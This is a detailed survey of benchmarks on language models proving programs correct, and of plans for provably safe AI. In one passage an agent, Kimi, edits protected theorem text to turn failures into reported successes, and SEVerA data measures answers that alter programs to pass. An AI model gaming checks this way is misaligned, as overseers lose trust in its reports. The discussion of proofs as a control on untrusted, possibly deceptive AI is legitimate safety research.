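| What counts as a success | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rule, all tasks | 161 | 59 (37%) | 56 (35%) | 35 (22%) |
| Program proved to meet a sound reference | 78 | 70 (90%) | 72 (92%) | 53 (68%) |
| Program proved to meet the agent's own valid specification | 157 | 151 (96.2%) | 142 (90.4%) | 118 (75.2%) |

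Only 78 tasks had a sound reference and no other defect that made them impossible, so a perfect agent that always wrote correct specifications could score at most about 48% under the official rule.

The last row leaves out only four tasks, whose fixed parts were defective. Two of these would have required proving conjectures that were open at the time, including the Collatz conjecture. For the other 157 tasks, the agent had to write a specification that was a defensible reading of the description, then write a program and prove that it met the specification.

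The 96.2% is less certain than the figures for sound references, because the agents judged which specifications were defensible. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable. The row also combines two runs per task, and an agent that writes its own specification may choose a reading that is easier to prove. But the middle row, which has neither problem, leads to much the same conclusion. The two strongest agents could do nearly all the sound tasks, so most of their failures under the official rule were due to faults in the benchmark.

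Even a sound reference can be a poor test of someone else's specification. Task 30 is to return the positive numbers in a list. For the list 3, −1, 2, the reference accepts both 3, 2 and 2, 3, but the agents' specifications required the original order and accepted only 3, 2. Both readings are reasonable, but the agents failed the task because their specifications were not equivalent to the reference. The audit found 13 tasks of this kind. Asking Claude for several readings of each unmatched task hardly helped, since only 15 of its 290 additional specifications matched a reference.

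### Errors that raise scores and errors that lower them

People wrote CLEVER's references, and translation by language models can add further mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues manually checked five successful answers for each combination of language and source in their benchmark. In roughly 9% of these answers the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation, so about a quarter proved something other than what the original task required.

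Each source contributed five answers regardless of its size, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The sample also contained only successful answers, so it cannot reveal specifications that no program can meet.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for both kinds of fault in five Lean benchmarks about mathematics. They checked about 10,300 problems, including copies and revised versions. Their software gave 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable proof of the fault. Neither number is an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions, and half of the 398 concern unproved axioms or placeholders in one benchmark, ProverBench.

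Many of the warnings are about arithmetic. Lean defines 2 / 0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0. Definitions like these can also make code specifications wrong. CLEVER's task 153 ranks names by the number of capital letters minus the number of small letters. A name with one capital and three small letters should score −2, and one with one capital and two small letters −1, but the reference scores both as 0, so it can't rank them correctly.

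To see how faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and ran two small provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered scores instead. The provers did worse on a repaired version of ProofNet, a set of university mathematics problems, than on the original.

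These effects can partly cancel out, but how far they do depends on the prover. Take an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, of which 80 are sound, 10 are impossible and 10 are so weak that every prover solves them. If a prover solves a share s of the sound tasks, its score is

0.8s + 0.1.

| Share of sound tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% |

Statements that are too weak raise the weak prover's score, and impossible tasks lower the strong prover's, so the gap between the provers looks smaller than it is. As provers improve, impossible tasks become the larger problem. Counting refutations as well as proofs stops impossible tasks from lowering scores, but weak statements still raise them.

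DafnyBench is largely free of impossible tasks, because every program came with annotations that worked, but weak specifications can still make its tasks easier.

When the model writes the program, ordinary tests can reveal a weak specification. Breen and colleagues built a separate benchmark of 250 programming-contest problems, LCB-Pro-Dafny, and manually removed or revised specifications that were contradictory or too weak. They also translated each verified solution into Python and ran it on the contest's tests. A verified solution that fails these tests suggests a fault in the specification, unless the translation is wrong or the program is too slow.

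### Answers that change the task

A score can also be misleading if the model changes a sound task. Graders generally reject answers that skip part of the proof, add an unproved assumption, or alter text the model was supposed to leave alone, but DafnyBench's original rules did not cover changes to the program.

In Sosso and colleagues' early runs, Kimi often edited protected parts of the Lean file, sometimes adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting the specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. The researchers then added a check that restored the original text and reported the forbidden edit to the agent. After three unsuccessful retries, the attempt counted as a failure.

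The verification software can also have bugs. In Lean versions before 4.20, a bug in the tactic `apply?` could make a proof appear successful even though the kernel had not checked the theorem in the usual way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. They recommend a separate checker, such as the Lean Comparator that EasyProver uses, but warn that it doesn't cover every such bug.

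The best figures on how often models alter DafnyBench programs come from *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It compared the grammatical structure of each answer with that of the original program, ignoring annotations. Answers counted as violations if the program had changed or Dafny could not parse them. All the procedures used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the test set seems to have had 710 programs.

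| Procedure | Dafny accepts the answer | Dafny accepts it and the program is unchanged | Answers that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 71.1% | 68.7% | 10.3% |
| DafnyBench baseline | 84.0% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| SEVerA without constraints | 84.8% | 79.2% | 7.9% |
| SEVerA | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0% |

Rule-breaking raised the scores by less than the last column suggests, because most of the answers that broke the rule failed verification anyway. The model alone gained 71.1 − 68.7 = 2.4 points from rule-breaking. The baseline gained the same amount, and SEVerA without constraints gained 5.6 points.

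Small gains like these can still change a ranking. SEVerA without constraints did slightly better than the baseline when judged by Dafny alone, but slightly worse after the comparison with the original programs. Both gaps are small enough that chance could explain them.

In SEVerA, one model writes a program that controls how another model does the task. Without constraints, the system looks for a control program that gets good results, and no rule stops it from altering the code. The full version checks every answer against such a rule and tries again if the answer breaks it. After a fixed number of tries, it uses a fallback that is known to obey the rule. For example, returning the original program unchanged would obey the rule without solving the task. The checks and the fallback together guarantee the 0% in the last column. The full version also had the highest score, so obeying the rule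 did not make it solve fewer tasks.

If altered programs raised the 2024 scores by a similar amount, they would explain little of the difference between 68% and the later scores above 90%, though the effect could have been larger or smaller with that year's models and checks. Shortcuts can matter much more when models write their own programs, as with the copied formulas that Gloeckle and colleagues' check rejected.

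### Have the models seen the answers?

DafnyBench's GitHub programs were public before 2024, with the annotations that a model has to restore, so models may have seen the answers in training. According to *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025), only 409 GitHub repositories contained Dafny code, compared with over 15 million for Python. DafnyBench therefore draws on a large part of the public Dafny code from which models could have learned the language. Models are less likely to have seen answers to miniCodeProps, because its problems come from a collection that has been public since 2015 but doesn't supply Lean proofs.

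A model trained on a file can't necessarily reproduce the answer, particularly if the file appeared only once or twice in the training data. Progress on DafnyBench also suggests that memorization was not the main cause of the higher scores. A model that had memorized the annotations should succeed on its first attempt, yet GPT-5.5 did barely better on first attempts than Claude 3 Opus had in 2024. But both models may have been trained on the files, so this comparison can't show how many of their first-attempt successes came from memorization.

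New tasks would avoid some of this uncertainty. Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues presented TACoDafny at POPL 2026, a conference on programming languages. TACoDafny automatically builds Dafny benchmarks from descriptions of programming tasks. It produced 76 verified programs from the first 200 problems on LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. The abstract gives no model scores.

Dafny tasks adapted from LeetCode are only partly new. Their specifications and annotations may be new, but the problems are well known, and solutions in other languages are easy to find. The same applies to many of the 6,174 tasks that Bursuc and colleagues call new, since they translated them from existing problems and documentation. A model could have seen the algorithm in training and still have to work out the proof, which is what these benchmarks are meant to test.

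Another approach is to disguise familiar tasks. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) does this with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which players prove basic facts of arithmetic from a few axioms. Li replaced characters in the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. For example, `add a b = add b a` might become `xq7 a b = xq7 b a`, which has the same proof apart from the names.

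Li varied how much of each name changed. At noise level λ, the chance of replacing a character was

P = λ^2.5.

At λ = 0.4, about 10% of characters change, so most names would still be recognisable. At λ = 1, every character changes. Five models tried each of the 68 problems five times at each of six noise levels, including zero.

| Model | p-value for differences in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 |
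| GPT-4o | 0.024 |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.31 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the noise level had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, accuracy fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o but did not clearly change for the other three, which Li classes as reasoning models. All five models took longer when the names were disguised.

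Li's conclusion that the reasoning models kept the same accuracy is too strong, because a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that there was no effect, and GPT-5's is close to the threshold. It is also unclear whether the other two models' accuracy dropped because they had relied on memorised proofs. The name `add` helps even a model that wasn't trained on the proof, because it suggests which facts are likely to be true and useful. A model might also recognise arithmetic from its structure despite the new names, although Li saw no model do so explicitly.

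The experiment covered only elementary arithmetic, and the models got no feedback from Lean. It is therefore weak evidence about agents that prove programs correct over many turns.

Sosso and colleagues tried a different control for CLEVER by running GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff is before CLEVER's release, on 16 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.1 reported that the reference was faulty in seven of the nine faulty tasks and in none of the other seven, so finding these faults did not depend on having seen the benchmark. It completed 31 of 80 proof attempts, compared with 52 for GPT-5.4. That gap could come from GPT-5.4's exposure to CLEVER or from its being a newer and stronger model.

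Memorized proofs are unlikely to explain some of the best Lean results, because CLEVER came with complete correctness proofs for only four tasks and the VeriContest theorems had no earlier Lean proofs.

*Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, an article by Galois, a company that works on software verification, calls for benchmarks whose tasks stay secret, because scores on public ones come to reflect memorization. But Sosso and colleagues could find the faults in CLEVER only because it was public, so a secret benchmark would need independent reviewers with access to its specifications.

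It is unknown how much contamination contributes to DafnyBench scores above 90%. Nobody seems to have tested current models on a disguised version of the benchmark, or on comparable Dafny programs written after the models' training ended. A disguised version would be easy to make. A script could rename the variables and methods in each program and its original annotations, run Dafny to confirm that the result still verifies, and then remove the annotations.

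## Does success on small programs carry over to large ones?

Success on small programs carries over in part. In October 2026, Claude proved that, under certain conditions, code from 123 open-source libraries would not crash on any input smaller than 64 MB. In the same month, EasyProver proved only about half of a new set of statements about short Rust programs, although it had settled almost every task in several older Lean benchmarks. Large software is difficult to prove correct for several reasons, and each test covers only some of them.

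### Programs with several functions

Dafny verifies one method at a time. When one method calls another, Dafny uses only the called method's specification, not its code, so each specification must be strong enough for every caller.

In the program below, `DigitSum` adds up the digits of a number, so 47 gives 11. `Combine` passes the result to `SumTo`, the summing loop from the first section.

```
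method DigitSum(n: int) returns (r: int)
  requires n >= 0
{
  r := 0;
  var m := n;
  while m > 0
    invariant m >= 0 && r >= 0
  {
    r := r + m % 10;
    m := m / 10;
  }
}

method Combine(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
{
  var d := DigitSum(n);
  s := SumTo(d);
}
```

Dafny accepts `DigitSum` but reports an error in `Combine`. `SumTo` requires a number that is at least 0, and `DigitSum` has no postcondition, so Dafny must allow for a value of `d` such as −5. The loop invariant in `DigitSum` rules this out, but Dafny doesn't use it when it checks `Combine`. Adding `ensures r >= 0` to `DigitSum` removes the error.

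*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a digit-sum function that failed in this way. The paper's benchmark, DafnyComp, has 300 programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which each function's output is the next one's input. The functions are Python solutions to LeetCode problems that Claude Sonnet 4 translated into verified Dafny. Xu and colleagues then removed the specifications but kept the loop invariants and assertions. The model being tested has to write specifications that allow the whole program to verify.

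In September 2025, the best of 13 models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which verified 7% of the programs with up to eight attempts at each. (The paper gives an average of 3.69% for all the models, but the scores in its table average about 1.3%.) For the conference version, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added 100 programs whose functions call each other in more complicated patterns. In that version, the best model verified 2% of the chains with eight attempts, and most models verified less than 1%.

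The 2025 version sorts 900 failures by cause:

| Name in the paper | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification fragility | 39.2% | A specification lacks a condition that another function needs, as in `DigitSum` |
| Implementation–proof misalignment | 21.7% | The annotations contradict the code or each other. One answer contained `assert 0 >= 1` |
| Reasoning instability | 14.1% | An invariant holds at the start but not after every pass, or the argument for termination is missing |
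| Other | 25.0% | Syntax errors, timeouts and the rest |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models' architecture prevents them from reasoning across functions. The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because DafnyComp differs from DafnyBench in more than the number of functions. In DafnyComp, the model writes the specifications instead of the annotations. The functions are also harder, since Xu and colleagues chose them from roughly the most complicated 30% of their source.

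A rough calculation suggests that these other differences matter. Suppose that a model has a 68% chance of verifying each function, which was Claude 3 Opus's success rate on DafnyBench programs, and that its failures are independent. It would then verify a chain of three functions about 31% of the time (0.68³), but the actual scores were far lower.

The models also seem to have made each attempt independently, without seeing error messages from earlier ones. Scores on VERINA were similarly low when models had a single attempt in 2025, and a year later agents settled every task in it. DafnyComp is therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 wrote poor specifications for connected functions, but weak evidence about current agents.

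### Machine arithmetic, loops and mutation

Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS because EasyProver had so few unsolved tasks left. A language model wrote Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. Of the 2,356 problems they tried, 2,045 gave a program that passed its tests and produced the same outputs in both languages. Another model then wrote 11,533 statements about these programs, for example that a program returns the right answer or never fails.

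The programs are short, but the translation preserves details of real code that benchmarks often leave out.

Machine arithmetic is one of them. The binary search from DafnyBench calculates the middle position as `(lo + hi) / 2`, which is always safe with Dafny's unlimited integers. An unsigned 32-bit integer can't exceed 4,294,967,295. If `lo` is 2 billion and `hi` is 3 billion, their sum, 5 billion, doesn't fit, although the middle position, 2.5 billion, would. In the Lean translation, every addition returns either a number or a failure, and the prover must show that the failure can't happen, as in Verus.

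Aeneas also splits each loop into two definitions. One carries out a single pass and returns either a new state or a final result, and the other keeps calling it. For the summing loop, the state is the pair (i, s). With n = 3, the passes go like this:

| State before | Result |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | continue with (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | continue with (2, 3) |
| (2, 3) | continue with (3, 6) |
| (3, 6) | done, return 6 |

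The prover has to find an invariant for these pairs and show that the loop eventually returns a result. A loop inside another loop adds more definitions, and each may need its own lemmas.

Mutation means changing data in place, such as overwriting one element of an array. Lean's functions can't do this, so Aeneas replaces the change with a function that builds a new array. For position 1 of the array [4, 7, 9], the translation returns the current value, 7, and a function that turns any value v into the array [4, v, 9]. A proof about a sorting program has to follow many such replacements and show each time that the length and the other elements are unchanged.

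Ganguly and colleagues gave EasyProver, running on Fable 5, up to 30 minutes to prove each of 2,000 statements. It proved 1,054 of them (52.7%). The rate fell from 66.7% on problems that LeetCode rates easy to 37.6% on hard ones. The rate also varied by kind of statement, from 84.1% for statements about edge cases, such as an empty input, to 31.0% for explicit contracts, which state preconditions and postconditions.

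Some of the unproved statements may be false. Ganguly and colleagues had removed statements for which random testing found a counterexample, but random testing misses some false statements. The time limit probably mattered too, though the paper gives no results for longer runs.

The VeriContest agents proved all of a similar set of theorems, which is a reason not to treat 52.7% as a limit on what agents can do. The two projects used different models, translations, statements and time limits, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

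Assembly code has even more machine detail than Rust. *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,284 statements from s2n-bignum, a library of fast arithmetic routines that Amazon Web Services uses for cryptography. Human experts had already proved these statements in HOL Light, another proof assistant. In a typical correctness statement, if the processor's registers and memory meet certain conditions, then running a given sequence of instructions leaves the right number in the right place. To prove it, the experts cut the sequence into segments and worked out the effect of each instruction on every possible starting state.

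In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex proved 4.4% of the statements with medium reasoning effort and 5.3% with high effort. It had one attempt at each and couldn't run HOL Light. The prompt contained the statement and one example of a proof, but not the definitions the statement relied on. These conditions alone could explain a low score.

The tasks also vary greatly in size. One is to show that "p or not q" equals "not (not p and q)" for every bit of two machine words, which takes two tactics. At the other extreme, HOL Light takes hours just to check a finished proof. The overall score doesn't show how much the model's success depended on task size.

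### Verified but too slow

LCB-Pro-Dafny, the set of 250 contest problems that Breen and colleagues published in June 2026, tests models on harder algorithms without the machine detail. The model receives an English description and a Dafny specification, and writes both the program and the proof. Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny, the repair loop with running notes, with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

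| | Easy (100) | Medium (100) | Hard (50) | All (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one attempt: verified | 13% | 14% | 4% | 11.6% |
| AxDafny: verified | 75% | 52% | 28% | 56.4% |
| AxDafny: verified and passed the contest's tests | 32% | 6% | | |

AxDafny's 56.4% is well below its 92.7% on DafnyBench, where it is given the program. Many of the verified programs also failed the contest's original tests. Of the 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 took too long and 4 used too much memory. Of the 52 for medium problems, only 6 passed.

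None of these solutions failed because of a wrong answer. The specifications require the right result but don't limit the time or memory a program may use. For n equal to a trillion, the summing loop needs a trillion passes, while a program that returns `n * (n + 1) / 2` needs a single calculation. Both meet the same specification. Slow programs can also be easier to verify, because their code often follows the specification closely.

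The problem is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the test results, because solutions translated from Dafny into Python handle sets and tables more slowly than ordinary Python. Some of the algorithms may therefore have been fast enough.

### The code of 123 libraries

The strongest evidence that proofs can cover large programs comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026). Anthropic's researchers worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, on libraries from OSS-Fuzz. This Google project looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test calls into a library at a particular point.

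The researchers turned the expected result of each fuzz test into a statement about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each statement requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data.

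Claude proved such statements for 239 entry points in the 123 libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. Claude wrote them for Rocq, a proof assistant that, like Lean, has a small kernel, and the kernel checked them.

The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, as Smith reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions at about 600,000 lines, or some 33 lines per instruction. Reading all of this would be impractical, but people do need to examine the statements and the model of the computer, because the kernel takes both as given.

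Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Trying to prove the code correct can expose such a bug because the proof has to cover the rare input that triggers it.

The result has several limits:

- The proofs assume a particular model of the Linux operating system and of a RISC-V processor, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory.
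- They cover only the chosen entry points, so other parts of a library may still contain bugs.
- Claude failed to prove some targets, so the 239 successes are not a success rate.
- A program can satisfy the statement without doing its job. An XML reader that rejected every file would never crash.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic invited others to check the work. The published material includes the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, and the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove.

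RISC-V is easier to model than x86, the type of processor in many ordinary computers. But *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported on 30 October that language models and human experts had together produced a proof about a complete 64-bit x86 Linux program, including the parts of the standard C library it contains. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

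### Bug fixes in existing projects

For most changes to software, the desired behaviour is specific to the project, and somebody has to work out what it is. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 500 real issues from Python projects. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to judge whether a model has fixed each issue. The projects are large, but the average fix affects only two functions and 14 lines.

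Verifying everything a fix depends on would be impractical, so Ma and colleagues verify only the new code and write axioms to describe the existing functions it calls. They test these axioms on many inputs but don't prove them.

In one issue, matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, cut off part of a histogram. The fix must calculate the smallest rectangle that contains every point of the drawing. For the points (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 7), the rectangle runs from 1 to 4 horizontally and from 2 to 7 vertically. The specification requires every point to lie inside the rectangle and each side to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, larger rectangles containing the points would also be correct. An existing function is assumed, as an axiom, to return the points unchanged when set to keep them all.

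In September 2026, Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 different amounts of help. The ranges are for three verification tools:

| Help or instructions | Issues fixed, according to the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| Instructions to write a formal specification and verify the fix | 83.8–85.6% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
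| A structured specification in English | 97.8% |

Giving Claude a correct specification raised its score by about ten points, but having Claude write its own did not help. The English version raised the score at least as much as the formal one, so most of the gain must have come from knowing exactly what the fix should do. The specifications were unusually informative because the model that wrote them had seen the correct fix and the hidden tests.

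The formal specifications also helped Claude do well on a stricter check, which looked for inputs on which its fix behaved differently from the official one. This check reduced the score from 85.0% to 58.2% without help, and from 97.8% to 80.0% with the English specification. Claude still solved about 94% of the issues when it had the formal specification and also had to prove its code correct.

(The paper says that the stricter check overturned 26.8% of the fixes that had passed the tests. The drop is actually 26.8 percentage points, or about 32% of those fixes.)

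Only 56% of the specifications that Claude wrote itself passed a review by other language models. The rest usually failed because they covered only part of the behaviour that the issue required. A fix can meet such a specification and still be wrong in a function the specification omits. This problem could be worse in larger changes, which have more behaviour to cover.

### Four separate difficulties

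Length, dependence between parts, machine detail and finding the right statement all make large software hard to verify, but they don't always occur together.

| Test | Length | Dependence between parts | Machine detail | Finding the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyComp | no | yes | no | yes |
| AEGIS | no | no | yes | no |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | no | no | no | no |
| s2n-bignum-bench | partly | partly | yes | no |
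| Anthropic's library proofs | yes | yes | yes | very little |
| SWE-Proof, with Claude's own specifications | no | partly | no | yes |

LCB-Pro-Dafny shows that a task can be hard without any of the four, simply because the algorithm is hard.

Long programs cause particular trouble for tools that rely on an SMT solver. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 complex algorithms, many of them within hours or a few days. One of the algorithms tests whether a graph stays connected after any two nodes are removed. They found that Dafny could prove every obligation separately and still fail on the complete file, because the solver then had more facts to search through. Small changes to a proof could also affect the solver unpredictably. Their procedure therefore has one stage for proving the obligations individually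 and another for making the whole file verify. A person supervised the work and approved each specification before the proof began.

Rocq and Lean largely avoid this problem because a lemma stays proved once the kernel has accepted it, however many others follow. This helps explain how a proof can grow to hundreds of thousands of lines.

When parts of a program depend on each other, a proof may need facts from elsewhere in the project, and changing one function's specification can break the proofs of all its callers. DafnyComp's artificial chains are a limited test of this. Two newer benchmarks use real projects. VeriSoftBench, cited by Rao and colleagues as related work, has 500 Lean tasks set in whole software repositories. VeruSAGE-Bench, introduced in *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025), has 849 tasks from eight verified Rust systems.

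Machine-level detail adds many small proof obligations, but the library proofs show that a model can handle large numbers of them. The low score on s2n-bignum-bench is weaker evidence than those proofs, because the model tested had no tools and only one attempt.

The library proofs mostly avoided the difficulty of finding the right statement to prove, because "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main obstacle is choosing the specification, the model of the program and the assumptions. SWE-Proof supports this view, because Claude could verify its fixes but often left part of the required behaviour out of its specifications.

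Proving a program correct is easier when a precise description of what it should do already exists. According to OpenNET, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a format for compressed data, follows the published standard. Most software has no such standard, so its specification has to come from people's often incomplete descriptions of what they want.

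## What do the scores mean for plans to build provably safe software?

Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to act only through software that comes with a proof of its safety. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out such a plan and calls for a large collection of correct programs with specifications and proofs. Tegmark later co-wrote the papers on DafnyBench and on Bursuc and colleagues' vericoding benchmark. The rise in scores since then means that proofs about code have become much easier to produce, which removes one obstacle to the plan, but deciding what to prove is still difficult.

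### Proofs from an untrusted author

The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A very capable AI system might deceive people, but it can't make a sound checker accept a false theorem. People could therefore run code from a system they don't trust, as long as the code comes with a proof and they trust the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a checker can be very small. One for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has 300 lines of Python. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, told Lorica (2026) that two of the checkers for Lean proofs now have correctness proofs.

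Software that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips to refuse any program without one, and machines that make DNA to demand a proof of safety before they start. They divide the work of producing proof-carrying code into four steps:

| Step | Who does it in the plan | Benchmarks that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the algorithm | AI | None beyond textbook and contest algorithms |
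| Write the specification | People, with help from AI | VERINA and CLEVER, in part |
| Write the code | AI | The vericoding benchmark, AlgoVeri and others |
| Prove that the code meets the specification | AI | Nearly all, including DafnyBench and miniCodeProps |

Discovering the algorithm is a problem because much of what AI systems can do exists only inside neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. They propose that AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which software extracted a Python program for addition from a trained network. The researchers then used Dafny to prove the algorithm worked for all numbers, not only those in the training data.

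Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. A statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof, by Gödel's completeness theorem. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. This argument applies to a mathematical description of the computer, which may leave out something about the real machine. It also doesn't guarantee that the proof is short enough to find.

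Some proponents of provably safe software expected AI to make the search for proofs easier by splitting them into parts. If each symbol in a proof could be one of two, a 40-symbol proof would have 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. A lemma that divides the proof into two 20-symbol halves reduces this to 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, or about two million. Real provers don't search this blindly, and someone has to find the right lemma, but splitting later raised scores on VERINA considerably.

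### Adding a model of the world

A proof about code covers only what happens inside the computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea to effects outside it. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
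- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of failure instead of a promise that failure is impossible. Suppose a proof shows that a system will stay safe for n steps if the world model is right, and that the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step. The chance that the system really stays safe is then at least

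(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Even a flawless proof gives a weak guarantee if the model is slightly unreliable and the system runs for a long time.

In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, which is close to the benchmarks, an AI system translates a program from C to Rust and proves that the two versions are equivalent and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. The world model needs to contain only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. DafnyBench is simpler still because its programs have preconditions but no attackers. Another example, a household robot that must not harm anyone, would require a model of people as well as of rooms and furniture.

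### What the scores changed

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and proving it correct "the two really hard steps". A year later, Loughridge and colleagues wrote that verifying a program could easily take more than ten times as much human work as writing it. They hoped that AI would fully automate verification, which "would drive its cost to near-zero". In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues predicted more cautiously that AI would dramatically reduce the cost of bug-free software. They also imagined a future in which people write only specifications.

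The 2024 scores made provably safe software look far off. A model that failed on a third of DafnyBench's short programs was unlikely to be able to verify an operating system. According to Tolmach and Klaus, experts took years to verify even seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C.

Low scores were evidence that the plan would be hard to carry out, not that it would be unsafe. If an AI system can't find a proof, the checker rejects the program and nobody runs it. People then have to write the proof themselves or do without a useful program. A wrong specification is more dangerous, because the checker may then accept a harmful program.

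Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification, long a fringe pursuit, into mainstream software engineering. By late 2026, the forecast had largely come true for short programs that already have a specification. Serbanuta and colleagues' agents proved theorems about contest programs at a median cost of $1.20 each. Two years earlier, Misu and colleagues had reported spending more than four hours on each handwritten Dafny exercise. Those hours included writing the program and the specification, so the comparison is rough, but the cost of proofs has clearly fallen a lot.

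None of the benchmarks tests whether an AI system's own behaviour is safe. Their programs do things like sort lists and search arrays, and the models that write the proofs are unverified neural networks. A model could prove every program in DafnyBench correct and still deceive its users or help one of them make a weapon. A high score shows only that the model can do one of the jobs the plan requires.

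### Can harm be defined formally?

The main objection to the plan is that proofs apply to formal descriptions, while the worst dangers from AI involve people and the physical world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the Perseverance rover's Mars landing as an example. Engineers verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

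Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A simulation of a person would also have to start from detailed measurements of that person's body. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to check that their DNA machine was the one the proof described.

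Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure might work in ordinary cases but fail once an AI system optimizes heavily for it. If the measure were the number of complaints, for example, the system could reduce that number by making complaints difficult to file.

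Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. If a machine is safe below 60 degrees, a model that correctly predicts a temperature below 50 is good enough. Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, also proposes monitoring the system while it runs. If the measurements don't match the model, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over.

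A critic commenting on Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to expect useful approximations of this kind, and says monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The point about monitoring is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. The doubt about approximations is more serious. A limit on the harm a new virus could do is useless if it is so high that it rules nothing out, and nobody has shown how to calculate a better one. The benchmarks don't help settle this dispute, because none of them includes a model of people or the physical world.

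### Narrower guarantees

Supporters also argue that many useful properties don't require a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA machines that can't make certain known pathogens. Proving that a machine can't make those pathogens is much easier than proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless. Memory safety is another such property, and Anthropic's proofs that library code doesn't crash are also guarantees of this narrower kind.

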